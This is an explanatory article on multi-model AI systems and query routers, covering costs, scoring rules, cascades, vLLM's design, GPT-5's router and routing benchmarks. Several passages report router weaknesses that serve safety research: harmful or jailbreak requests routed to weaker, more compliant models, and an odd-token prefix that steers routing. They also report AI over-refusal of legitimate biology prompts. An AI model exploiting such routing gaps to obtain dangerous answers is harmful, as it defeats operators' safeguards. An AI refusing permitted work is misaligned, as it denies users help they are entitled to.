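# Routing queries among several AI models, and what it does to safety

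## What a system of several models is, and why people build one

A multi-model system is a group of separately trained AI models that a company offers as one service. The user types into one box and sees one product name, and a component called a router reads each query and picks the model that will answer it. The models discussed here are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply. The set of models a router can pick from is its pool.

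Suppose an assistant of this kind receives three queries. One user wants a recipe for lentil soup. Almost any model can supply one, so a router set up to save money will probably pick a small, cheap model. Another user takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether ibuprofen is safe with it. That query might go to a model trained on medical text, or to the strongest general model in the pool. A third user asks for instructions to make a nerve agent. The operator wants this request refused, and can either send it to a model that reliably refuses or stop it before any model receives it. A router that chooses only by subject and difficulty isn't designed to do either. It may send the request to the small, cheap model, or to a chemistry specialist, which is the model best able to comply.

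A general model would probably answer the drug question too. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical question answering, counted outright refusals by four general commercial models across nine languages. GPT-4o had the highest overall rate, at 0.44%, and refused only 2% of the time even in Zulu, the language it refused in most often. Since general models rarely refuse medical questions, the reason to use a medical specialist has to be that it gives better answers.

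### The basic terms

A general aligned model handles many subjects, and its developer has trained it to be helpful, follow the developer's rules and refuse harmful requests. A specialist model serves one field, such as medicine, law or code. Developers sometimes build a specialist from the start, but more often they fine-tune an existing model by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples from the field. *Doing More with Less*, a 2026 survey of routing methods by Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, gives Mathstral (mathematics) and Google's Med-PaLM (medicine) as examples of specialist models.

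A refusal is a reply that declines the request, but in practice it isn't always clear which replies count. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models biology research prompts and sorted the replies into five classes: full compliance, partial compliance with something left out, indirect refusal (the model deflects, or answers a narrower question), direct refusal, and replies with no usable content. The models refused 30% of the time if only direct and indirect refusals count, and 47% if partial compliance and unusable replies count too. Two studies can therefore report quite different refusal rates for the same behavior.

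Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, such as when a model won't answer "how do I kill a stuck process on my laptop" because of the word "kill". This is annoying in a chat but can be more serious in automated work. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model is running a chain of protein-design tools, one refusal at any step ends the whole run.

A model's harm rate is the share of harmful requests to which it gives a harmful answer. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) score each model's answer to each request as 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, then average each model's scores. On their main set of chat requests, an answer counted as harmful if either of two AI judges marked it so. A low harm rate is not enough to judge a model by, because a model that refused every request would have a harm rate of zero. In a pool of 44 models, they found that the one with the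 lowest harm rate refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

A safety classifier is a small separate model that flags requests or answers as risky. Operators can place one before the router, so that flagged requests go to a more cautious model or to none. They can also use one to trigger a fallback, a switch to another model after the first choice is blocked, as Anthropic does with its model Claude Fable.

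### Mixtures of models and mixtures of experts

Engineers also call a multi-model system a "mixture of models". The term is prominent in the work of vLLM, an open-source project that publishes a router and software for running language models on servers. In July 2026 vLLM's *Beyond a Single Model* defined a mixture of models as "a versioned composite model" that handles each request through "a preference-conditioned, resource-bounded path across independent models and operators". The user reaches the system through one interface and gets one result, which the people running the system can trace to its source.

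In this definition, "versioned" means that the combination of models carries a single version number, as one model would. "Preference-conditioned" means that the path depends on the operator's priorities. One version might minimize delay, while another might minimize cost while maintaining a minimum quality. "Resource-bounded" means that each request can use only a limited amount of resources. The path may continue past the first model, since the system may check an answer or combine several. The same post contrasts such a system with a conventional model, roughly as follows.

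| | Conventional model | Mixture of models |
|---|---|---|
| What does the work | One trained model | A governed system of models |
| Source of specialization | Mainly the model's own weights | Independent specialists |
| How an answer comes about | One generation path | Picking a model, escalating to a stronger one, checking, merging answers, or a set workflow |
| What the builder optimizes | One model's quality and efficiency | The whole system's quality, cost, speed, safety, privacy and energy use |
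| Where it runs | One runtime | Cloud, data center and local devices |
| What the user sees | One model name | One model name |

This definition partly describes a goal, since vLLM lists a portable specification for such systems among its next steps. A gateway that only forwards traffic to several models does not meet the definition, because nobody is responsible for the quality of the whole system. "Multi-model system" is a looser term for any service that puts several separately trained models behind one name.

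A mixture of experts is a design for the inside of one model, not a system of several models. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a mixture of experts, some layers of the network hold several parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small gate activates only a few of them for each token. This lets the network grow while limiting the computation per token. Varangot-Reille and colleagues describe the usual gate as a single linear layer followed by a softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions that add up to one. The gate and the experts are trained together, and the set of experts stays fixed after training. Nobody assigns experts to subjects such as medicine or law, so any specialization develops during training.

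The routers discussed here sit outside the models. A router typically chooses a model once per request, while a mixture-of-experts gate chooses experts at every token. Its operator can rewrite its rules or replace a model in the pool without retraining the others. Its choice can also depend on factors outside a network's internal computation, such as a model's price or whether its provider is online. The two designs are compatible, and according to vLLM, a mixture-of-experts model can be one of the models in a pool.

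This difference matters for safety. All the experts inside one model share a training objective, and a developer tests and releases them together. The models in a pool may come from rival companies with different rules about what to refuse, and some may have had little safety training.

### Why operators build them

Cost is the most common reason. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared 12 commercial models in March 2023, when ten million tokens of input cost $30 with GPT-4 and $0.20 with the small model GPT-J. Prices have changed since, but the same reasoning applies. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, a product post of November 2026, argues that simple requests often make up much of a customer's traffic, so a customer who sends everything to the best model overpays, while one who defaults to a cheap model gets worse answers on the hard requests. AI agents, which carry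 out tasks in many steps, make the problem worse because one task can involve dozens of calls to a model, many of them routine, such as choosing the next tool. Varangot-Reille and colleagues also cite energy use as a concern.

Routing can also save time, because small models tend to respond faster and an easy question does not need a model that spends ten seconds reasoning first. Routing itself takes time, but usually not much. vLLM reports that in a demonstration system, keyword matching takes under a millisecond and detecting a query's subject takes 50 to 100 milliseconds. A scheme that waits for one model's answer before deciding whether to ask a stronger one can be slower than asking the stronger model straight away.

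Systems can also choose models for their knowledge of a field. The same demonstration has rules for a pool of six models, which send physics to GLM-4.7, mathematics to Qwen3-235B, difficult programming to DeepSeek-V3.2, and quick questions to the small gpt-oss-20b. People who build such systems hope the models' strengths will complement each other, and early evidence showed that even cheaper models could contribute. In a test on financial headlines, Chen and colleagues found that on about 6% of items GPT-4 was wrong and a cheaper model was right.

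Requirements about privacy and where data is kept can determine the choice of model before quality is considered. A hospital may have to keep patient records on its own machines, which rules out a stronger model in someone else's data center. vLLM treats such limits as hard constraints that the system must meet before it considers anything else. According to *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, 2026), companies can tell a router which providers they trust with their data, and some use routing to avoid sharing internal knowledge with the large AI labs. A pool that includes several providers also gives some protection against outages, since a service that depends on one provider goes down when that provider does.

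Most of these arguments come from people who build or sell routers. They may still be right, and the price differences are easy to verify. But the claim that a pool answers better than its best member needs its own evidence. So does the claim, made in a position paper on "expert orchestration", that systems of specialists would be safer than single large models.

### From cascades to products

The idea began as a way to save money. *FrugalGPT*, which *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) calls the original cascade for commercial language models, sent each query to a cheap model first and called a more expensive one only if the answer scored too low. Chen and colleagues reported that this could match the best single model at up to 98% lower cost. In a worked example on financial headlines, it cut the cost by 80% and was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than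 GPT-4. A year later, *RouteLLM* (2024) trained a router on human votes between pairs of answers. The router could choose a model before any had replied, and it more than halved costs on popular benchmarks with little loss of quality. OpenAI built a router into GPT-5 in 2025, and *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) lists it and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry as examples of commercial routing. In August 2026, the software-building service Replit announced automatic model choice for each task in *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026). That same month, Mills reported, the payments company Stripe agreed to pay more than $8 billion for OpenRouter, which offered 400 models to 8 million users as of May. By November, Microsoft was routing each request among more than 40 models from makers that included OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

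### One name, several standards

A person who uses one product under one name will reasonably expect one standard of behavior. If the assistant refused a dangerous request yesterday, it should refuse it today, even if the user rewords it as a physics problem. A multi-model system doesn't guarantee this, because the models differ in what they refuse and the router chooses which one answers each query.

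Models differ a great deal in what they refuse. In May 2026 Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts, and refusal rates ran from under 1% to about 95%. Many of those prompts were legitimate research questions, so a high refusal rate on them is not a good result. The results on 15 further prompts are more telling, because any well-aligned model should refuse them. These prompts asked for practical help in making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. Each model received each prompt five times.

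| Model | Maker | Refusals out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Google | 34 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 1 |

The gap between models from the same maker matters most here, because a large model and its small sibling are the kind of pair a cost-saving router chooses between. With GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini in the pool, these prompts would be refused either every time or about one time in nine, depending on a choice the user never sees. The test is small and covers only biology. It detected refusals by matching phrases at the start of each reply, which misses some hedged refusals. But on a sample of 150 replies, this method agreed with a panel of AI judges 97% of the time, and errors of that size could not produce a gap of 75 to 8.

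A model's refusal rate can also change with the operator's instructions and with new releases. On a subset of the prompts, Weidener and colleagues varied the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. Refusal rates changed by 27 to 87 percentage points for the three models not made by Anthropic. They barely changed for Anthropic's models, whose refusals on the 15 prompts above came from content filtering in the infrastructure around the model. What some models refuse may therefore depend on how an operator accesses them. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, so an operator who switches to a new release can change what the assistant refuses without changing the router.

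Routers built for quality and cost are not designed to correct for any of this. *LatentRouter* (2026), which describes one such router, warns that a cost-aware system may pick a weaker model for a safety-sensitive query. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) found that most of the routers they tested sent harmful requests mainly to the weaker of two models.

Some operators include safety in their routing rules. In vLLM's demonstration, the highest-priority rule assigns requests with typical jailbreak wording to gpt-oss-20b, the smallest model in the pool. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to ignore its restrictions. Because the rule depends on keywords, the router could miss a dangerous request in ordinary language and assign it by subject instead.

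Products differ in whether anyone can tell afterwards which model answered. Microsoft's router names the model in every response, so a developer can trace each step, although the developer's customers may still see only the name of the app. vLLM keeps a record of each decision for the operator, but its stated aim is that an application should never need to know which models are behind the name it calls.

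## How a router chooses a model

A typical router first turns the query into features, which are numbers or labels that describe the query. It then predicts how good each model's answer would be and how much that answer would cost. Finally, it combines the two predictions into one score per model and sends the query to the model with the highest score.

The features are often an embedding, a list of numbers that a small language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The router tested in *MultiTurnRoute* represents each message as 384 numbers. The model that computes them has about 22 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), while the smallest model in that router's pool has 600 million. A routing decision takes less than a millisecond.

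Depending on the data they have, builders may define quality as the chance that an answer is correct, a grade from an AI judge, or the chance that people would prefer the answer to another model's. Cost usually means price, though Varangot-Reille and colleagues note that it can also mean delay or energy use. Each model's price per token is known in advance, but the length of its answer isn't, so some routers predict the length as well.

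### The scoring rule

For a query q and a model M, Varangot-Reille and colleagues give a rule that amounts to this:

score(q, M) = predicted quality(q, M) − λ × cost(q, M)

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much predicted quality the operator will give up to save a dollar. Suppose a small model costs $0.001 per query and a large one costs $0.02. For an easy query, A, the router predicts a quality of 0.90 from the small model and 0.95 from the large one. For a harder query, B, it predicts 0.40 and 0.85.

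| Query | Weight per dollar | Small model's score | Large model's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.90 − 0.005 = 0.895 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 | Small |
| B | 5 | 0.40 − 0.005 = 0.395 | 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 | Large |
| A | 1 | 0.90 − 0.001 = 0.899 | 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 | Large |
| B | 1 | 0.40 − 0.001 = 0.399 | 0.85 − 0.02 = 0.83 | Large |

The large model costs $0.019 more per query. On A, its quality is 0.05 higher, so the two models tie at a weight of about 2.6 (0.05 divided by 0.019). On B, its quality is 0.45 higher, and they tie at about 23.7. The router sends both queries to the large model if the weight is below 2.6, and both to the small model if it is above 23.7. Between those values, it sends A to the small model and B to the large one. An operator can also set a budget, which rules out any model that costs more than a fixed amount per query, regardless of quality.

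The router does easy arithmetic on predictions that are hard to get right. At a weight of 5, the small model scores only 0.045 higher than the large model on query A, so a router that overrated the large model by 0.05 would choose it instead.

The rule also has no term for harm. Given a dangerous request, it favors the model with the best answer for the money, unless the builder's measure of quality counts a refusal as a good answer. Some routers, such as SCRouter, add a safety score.

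### Rules, lookups and classifiers

Some routers follow rules that their operators write by hand, such as "send anything that contains program code to the code model", instead of making predictions. Anyone can read such a rule and change it in minutes, but it fails on queries that its author did not foresee.

Sorting queries by subject has a similar weakness, even when a trained classifier does it. In one such system that Varangot-Reille and colleagues describe, accuracy was 77 to 97% in the specialist subjects but as low as 53% on queries in the "other" category. It is also hard to judge a query's difficulty from its subject, since a medical query may ask what a fever is or how three drugs interact.

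A nearest-neighbor router instead keeps a collection of old queries with a record of how well each model answered them. It finds the ones most similar to the new query and picks the model that did best on those. According to the same survey, using only one neighbor often does worse than choosing a model at random. Using several neighbors helps, but queries with similar wording can still differ in difficulty. For example, a router that compares texts would rate "Is 7 a prime number?" and "Is 1,000,003 a prime number?" as almost the same, though the second is harder to answer.

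Some routers compare groups of queries rather than single ones. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes UniRoute, which sorts old queries into clusters and records each model's error rate in each cluster. A new query goes to the model with the lowest error rate in its cluster, after an adjustment for cost. The operator can add a model by testing it on the existing clusters, without retraining anything. But the clusters have to suit the queries that arrive later. Varangot-Reille and colleagues cite one experiment in which clusters didn't carry over even from the training queries to the test queries.

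A trained classifier learns from examples which model will answer a query well. It can detect differences in difficulty that a subject label misses. In one comparison reported by Varangot-Reille and colleagues, routing by individual query reached 64.3% accuracy, compared with 52.2% for routing by subject. But the query-level router did worse on unfamiliar kinds of queries. This is a common result of distribution shift, a difference between the queries a router was tuned on and those it receives in use.

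Training data is another problem, because the usual method requires every model to answer every training query. A pool of 40 models and 10,000 queries would require 400,000 graded answers. Most classifiers also need retraining when the pool changes. Users can manipulate them too. Moslem and Kelleher report an attack in which a short string of odd tokens at the start of a query made the router send it to the expensive model.

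### Human votes as training data

*RouteLLM* avoided part of the data problem by using existing human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The router estimated the probability that GPT-4's answer would beat that of Mixtral-8x7B, a cheaper model. If the probability was above the operator's threshold, the query went to GPT-4. Raising the threshold saved money, so the threshold served the same purpose as λ in the scoring rule.

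The researchers tried four ways to make the estimate. Matrix factorization, a method from recommendation systems, was the most efficient. It gives each query and each model a short list of hidden traits and predicts a vote from how well the two lists match. Human votes alone were not enough, and adding comparisons made by an AI judge substantially improved the routers.

Later tests were less favorable. Varangot-Reille and colleagues cite an experiment in which RouteLLM's original method scored 56% and random routing scored 51%. They suggest that human votes may be unreliable. Training on votes can also lead a router to choose a model by the category of a query rather than by what the query asks for. Moslem and Kelleher connect this to the finding by Kassem and colleagues that routers sent jailbreak attempts to weaker models.

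### A language model as the router

A language model can also do the routing. Arch-Router, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reads the conversation and the operator's policies, then picks the policy that fits. For example, one policy might send legal summaries to one model, and another might send programming to a different model. The operator can rewrite the policies without retraining the router.

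Router-R1 alternates between reasoning about the query and calling other models, up to four times, and combines their responses. Moslem and Kelleher warn that routers of this kind add delay. They recommend them only where the savings on each expensive call justify the delay.

Newer services have made this approach much cheaper. OpenAI opened a public test of its Decisions API in October 2026. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *ChatGPT版Jev来了，一口气四连更* (2026), the API runs on GPT-6 Luna and can choose from a list of options, estimate a probability or give a grade. Suggested uses include model selection and risk screening. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and nothing for output, and says the API is up to ten times as fast as its ordinary interface to the same model. At that price, routing a 500-token query costs $0.00005, a twentieth of the cost of an answer from the small model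 in the example above.

### Cascades and when they stop

A cascade gets an answer from one model before deciding whether to try another. In *FrugalGPT*, a small scoring model uses the query and the answer to rate the answer's reliability. If the score falls below the threshold for that step, the system sends the query to the next model on a list, which has the same order for every query. The researchers used example queries to learn the order and the thresholds together.

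At the prices in the earlier example, every query costs at least $0.001, because the small model always runs. If the cascade escalates 30% of queries to the large model, the average cost is $0.007. If it escalates all of them, the average is $0.021, which is more than using the large model alone. Ignoring the cost of scoring, this cascade saves money if it escalates fewer than 95% of queries.

Raising the threshold catches more wrong answers but also sends more good answers to be redone. How bad this trade-off is depends on how well the system can tell good answers from bad ones.

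The simplest method is to ask the small model how confident it is, but in a comparison of eight methods that Moslem and Kelleher describe, self-reported confidence had little relation to whether the answer was correct. Small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity did better, but they require access to the model's weights, which commercial providers rarely give. AutoMix, another cascade, improves self-checking by showing the small model a few examples of how to verify an answer, then using a separate component to determine how much weight to give the result. In programming, a system can run tests on the code, although in one version the same model writes both the code and the tests.

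"Cascade routing" combines routing and cascading. After each answer, the system picks the best next model, and it can skip or reorder models in the list. The combination outperformed either method alone, but it still needs a good estimate of quality and may generate several answers to one query.

A scoring model that detects wrong answers may not detect harmful ones. If the cheap model gives accurate instructions for something dangerous, the answer may score well, and the request will never reach a stronger model that would have refused. The scoring model could also score a refusal as a failed answer, in which case the cascade would pass the request to a model that might comply.

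### Signals and policy in vLLM's router

Practical systems often mix several of these methods. vLLM's router does this by separating what the system detects from what the operator decides.

The first version of vLLM's router, from September 2025, used a classifier to give each query a fixed subject label, which determined whether the query got a quick answer or a slower one with reasoning. vLLM says real traffic soon exposed the limits of this design. A subject label doesn't cover privacy, language, the user's permissions or whether a cheap model is currently overloaded.

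vLLM replaced this design in January 2026. Simple heuristics and trained classifiers now produce signals, which are separate findings about the request, such as its subject, whether it contains personal data or whether it looks like a jailbreak. The operator's written rules combine the signals using Boolean logic (AND, OR and NOT) and reach a decision. The decision determines which selection algorithm to use, and the algorithm picks the model. A white paper on the system counted thirteen types of signal and thirteen selection algorithms. A release in June 2026 added a further stage, called projections, between the signals and the decisions.

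A hospital could use such a system to enforce the rule that if a request is about medicine AND contains patient data, it goes only to models on the hospital's own machines. Retraining the classifier might make it better or worse at spotting patient data, but it would not change the rule. vLLM applies the same principle to learning from past traffic, training offline so that the live system can't rewrite the policy unnoticed.

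This makes the router much easier to audit than one large classifier. A compliance officer can read the rule, and for any request the operator can look up the signals, the rule that applied, the algorithm and the model. But the rule depends on the signals, so if the classifier misses the patient data in a badly typed note, the rule won't apply and the note may go to an outside provider.

### GPT-5's router and what became of it

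The best-known router is probably the one OpenAI built into ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model (gpt-5-main) for most questions, a reasoning model (gpt-5-thinking) for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needs tools, and any explicit request by the user, such as "think hard about this".

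OpenAI kept training the router on data from actual use, including when users switched models by hand, how often they preferred the responses, and how often the answers were correct. Once a user reached a usage limit, "mini" versions of the two models answered the remaining queries, including hard ones. OpenAI planned to merge the models into one "in the near future".

None of these training signals measures harm directly, but the choice of model affected safety. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, on prompts about nonviolent crime, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for gpt-5-thinking. ChatGPT later began switching some sensitive conversations to another model for safety reasons.

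Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that after the launch, users resented losing control over which model they got, and some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. One startup founder told her: "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, thought the system might be sending parts of one query to different models and producing contradictions when it joined the answers. But he couldn't confirm this, and OpenAI has described only a choice between models.

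Users were also angry that OpenAI had removed several older models from ChatGPT on the day GPT-5 arrived. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) considered the loss of GPT-4o the biggest complaint. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, raised usage limits and said it had fixed faults in the routing. It also added manual "Fast" and "Thinking" modes alongside "Auto". Chief executive Sam Altman predicted that "most users will want Auto" (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*).

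Four months later OpenAI withdrew automatic switching from most of its users. From December 11, 2025, people on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, got the fast model GPT-5.2 Instant unless they asked for reasoning, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. The router had increased free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, according to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), but it had also reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because people preferred a quick answer to a better one.

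Under the scoring rule, the router seems to have put too little weight on delay for these users. Cost probably mattered too, since GPT-5.2 Instant was the cheapest model in its series.

Paying customers kept the router, but in March 2026 OpenAI moved it into a settings menu as "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits* describes a setting that lets a business customer's administrator redirect the router's reasoning requests to a smaller model, Thinking mini.

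By the end of October 2026, most paying users were choosing for themselves how much ChatGPT should think. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider that runs from Instant to Extra High, with every level using the same model, GPT-6 Sol. This is close to the merger OpenAI planned in 2025, although the separate "Pro" level still used another model.

Two parts of the old system remain. In the Business version, ChatGPT can still add reasoning automatically when the user has selected Instant, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* warns that this may use up the reasoning allowance. ChatGPT also still switches models because of usage limits. For example, a subscriber on the $200 plan who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking.

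In November 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Dots, its always-on AI agents, would automatically pick the best model for each task and could use several on the same job. Sood (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*, names GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra as the first additions to the pool of models. Waiting put off free users of the chatbot, but it may matter less here because an agent often works while its user is doing something else.

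### Routing over a conversation

In a conversation, a router can choose a model at each turn or keep the same one throughout. Choosing each time lets it save the strong model for hard turns. But the router then has to take earlier messages into account when a new one depends on them, and switching models adds overhead.

A router that reads only the latest message will treat "what should I eat?" as an ordinary question about food, even if the user has just described symptoms of COVID. Reading the whole conversation can cause the opposite error, as when a long piece of code from earlier outweighs a short question on a new subject. *MultiTurnRoute* tested how often context matters by removing all the earlier turns and checking whether the quality score dropped by at least 3 points on a 10-point scale. The score dropped that much for 58.7% of turns in WildChat, a collection of real conversations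 with ChatGPT, and for 54.2% in a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Whether a message is safe to answer can also depend on the earlier conversation. "How much should I add?" is harmless in a conversation about soup but not in one about poison, and a router that processes only that message can't distinguish the two cases.

Switching models during a conversation costs money because of caching. Before a model writes a reply, it has to process the whole conversation. The provider can store the results and reuse them at the next turn, and it charges less for the stored part. *MultiTurnRoute* cites prices for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet of $3.00 per million input tokens normally and $0.30 per million for stored ones. A model that is new to the conversation has nothing stored, so its provider charges full price for the whole conversation.

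If Claude Sonnet has all of a 20,000-token conversation stored, continuing with Sonnet costs $0.006 for the old text. Switching to a model with a list price of $1.00 per million tokens, a third of Sonnet's, costs $0.02 for the same text, more than three times as much.

*MultiTurnRoute* introduced a router, Chain-of-Route, that deals with both problems. It scores every model at every turn, using the same trade-off between quality and cost as the rule above. To estimate cost, it tracks how much of the conversation each model has stored and subtracts the discount. To estimate quality, it uses the last two exchanges and a running numerical summary of the conversation. A learned "gate", with a value between 0 and 1, controls how much this history counts. The gate averaged 0.78 on turns that depended on context and 0.28 on the others, although the training data did not label which were which.

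The researchers tested Chain-of-Route on a pool of five Qwen3 models, with an AI judge grading the replies. They drew 20,000 conversations from each of the two collections and held back a fifth for testing. Their main measure was the lowest cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which a router matched the quality of the strongest model in the pool.

| Router | Cost on WildChat | Cost on LMSYS-Chat-1M |
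|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| RouteLLM, which reads only the latest message | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| CSCR, the best of those that read only the latest message | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| A router with the full history and a fixed penalty for switching | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Chain-of-Route | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Chain-of-Route cost 20.3% less than the next best router on WildChat and about 17% less on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Its highest quality matched that router's on WildChat and was only slightly better on LMSYS-Chat-1M, so the benefit was almost entirely in cost. The savings were larger in long conversations, which have more stored text to reuse. On WildChat, Chain-of-Route's cost fell from 0.65 in two-turn conversations to 0.45 in those of eight or more turns, while CSCR's rose from 0.86 to 0.92.

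These savings depend heavily on prices. When the researchers raised the assumed price of stored tokens from 20% to 50% of the normal price, Chain-of-Route's cost on WildChat rose from 0.59 to 0.78, although it still beat the other routers. The pool's prices were also unusual. Its largest model, with 80 billion parameters, cost $0.15 per million input tokens, less than half the price of the one with 14 billion. Results could be quite different in a pool where the strongest model costs twenty times as much as the cheapest.

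Agents can have reasons besides money to stay with one model. The vLLM team points out that a model can be unsafe to switch to in the middle of an agent's session, and the subject labels its router originally used could not account for this. vLLM's June 2026 release added routing that keeps track of the session, and the team now treats when to switch models as something the router should learn.

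## How much routing gains over the best single model

There is good evidence that a router can match the quality of the best single model for less money, although the savings vary a lot. The router only has to find queries that a cheaper model can answer equally well. Saving money this way is often confused with giving better answers than any single model in the pool, which is much harder because the router has to find the queries that the best model gets wrong and send each one to a model that gets it right. The gains in quality are small, and much of the improvement comes from just recognizing the type of task.

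### The oracle and the best single model

The best single model is the one with the highest average accuracy when it answers every query. It is the natural baseline for a router, since an operator could use that model for everything instead.

The oracle is an imaginary router that picks a model with a correct answer whenever the pool contains one. Nobody can build it, because it would need to see the graded answers before choosing. The difference between the oracle's accuracy and the best single model's is called the oracle gap. It is an upper limit on what routing could add, but it can be far above what any real router could achieve. Suppose three models answer five queries:

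| Query | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Score | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Model A is the best single model, at 60%. The oracle scores 100% because at least one model got each query right. The 40-point gap looks like a strong argument for a router.

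But suppose queries 3, 4 and 5 are similarly worded questions about medieval history. To match the oracle, a router would have to send query 3 to A, query 4 to B and query 5 to C, which it could not work out from the wording. If it sends all three to B and the rest to A, it gets query 4 right but query 3 wrong, and still scores 60%.

Some of the right answers may also be luck. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options is right a quarter of the time. If eight models guess independently, at least one is right about 90% of the time, so the oracle scores about 90%. A router that picks a model before any of them answers would still average only 25%, because every model is guessing.

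Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, checked how much this kind of luck matters by sampling ten answers from each model on one benchmark and using the majority result. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of its lead over the best router remained. This check removes luck that varies from one attempt to the next, but it doesn't catch a model that picks the same lucky option every time.

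### How much of the gap a router recovers

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, measured how much of the gap usable routers recover. Their pool had eight small open models from six families, each with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models answered questions from four benchmarks: 300 each from ARC-Challenge (science), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and MMLU (57 academic subjects), and 200 from GSM8K (arithmetic word problems).

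Each router chose one model to call, based only on the question. The strongest router was a fine-tuned text encoder with eight outputs, each predicting whether a different model would answer correctly. Shihab and colleagues compared it with the best single model for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Strongest router | Oracle | Oracle gap | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
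| ARC-Challenge | 87.3% | 88.7% | 97.0% | 9.7 points | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag | 65.7% | 68.3% | 93.7% | 28.0 points | 9.3% |
| GSM8K | 66.0% | 67.5% | 86.0% | 20.0 points | 7.5% |
| MMLU | 60.7% | 63.0% | 91.3% | 30.7 points | 7.6% |

The router gained between 1.4 and 2.6 points, or 22 more right answers out of 1,100 questions. Gains this small could be chance. To check, the researchers fixed a list of eleven policies in advance. Eight of these each used one of the eight models for every question, and the other three were routers, including the strongest one. The researchers then calculated a 95% confidence interval for how much the best of the eleven beats the best single model. On all four benchmarks the interval starts at zero, and its upper limit ranges from 12.2 points on ARC-Challenge to 20.9 on GSM8K.

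The interval's lower end is zero. It can't be negative because the best single model is one of the eleven policies, and the uncertainty is too much larger than the gain for it to be positive. The calculation has to cover the oracle, eight models and eleven policies at once, so the margin for each is wide. On HellaSwag, the margin is roughly 8 points in either direction, compared with a gain of 2.6.

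The method is also deliberately cautious. It compares the lowest plausible score for the policies with the highest plausible score for the single models, even though all of them answered the same questions and an unusually hard set would have lowered every score. Routers may therefore still offer a gain, but 200 to 300 questions are too few to establish one by this method. By the same method, the best of the eleven policies does fall short of the oracle on every benchmark, by at least 17.5 points on MMLU.

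The routers may have recovered so little because they were poor, or because the question alone isn't enough to predict which model will get it right. Shihab and colleagues therefore define the most that any router could gain from the information it has before the models answer, a quantity that lies between the router's gain and the oracle's. They show how to bound it for a simple signal such as a subject label. Nobody knows its value for the full text of a question, so a better router may still be possible.

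Choosing a model after seeing the answers didn't reliably help either. One method ran all eight models and took the answer of the most confident one. On GSM8K, it corrected 16 of the best single model's mistakes but got 39 questions wrong that the best single model had answered correctly.

### Elaborate routers and simple ones

Research on routing had no standard test until *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) provided more than 405,000 recorded results from a range of language models. Those models are now several generations old. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and newer comparison that covers 33 models, 21 datasets and ten routers, including OpenRouter's commercial router.

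Li and colleagues used two pools. One had 20 small models of about 7 billion parameters each, tested on 15 datasets. The other had 13 flagship models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on ten datasets. They trained each router on 70% of the questions, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this five times with different splits. The results for the small models were:

| Method | Average accuracy | Parameters trained |
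|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.79% | None |
| RouterDC | 61.33% | About 7 billion |
| Best single model (Qwen3-8B) | 68.01% | None |
| GraphRouter | 70.29% | About 0.1 million |
| EmbedLLM | 71.24% | About 12 million |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.88% | About 14 billion |
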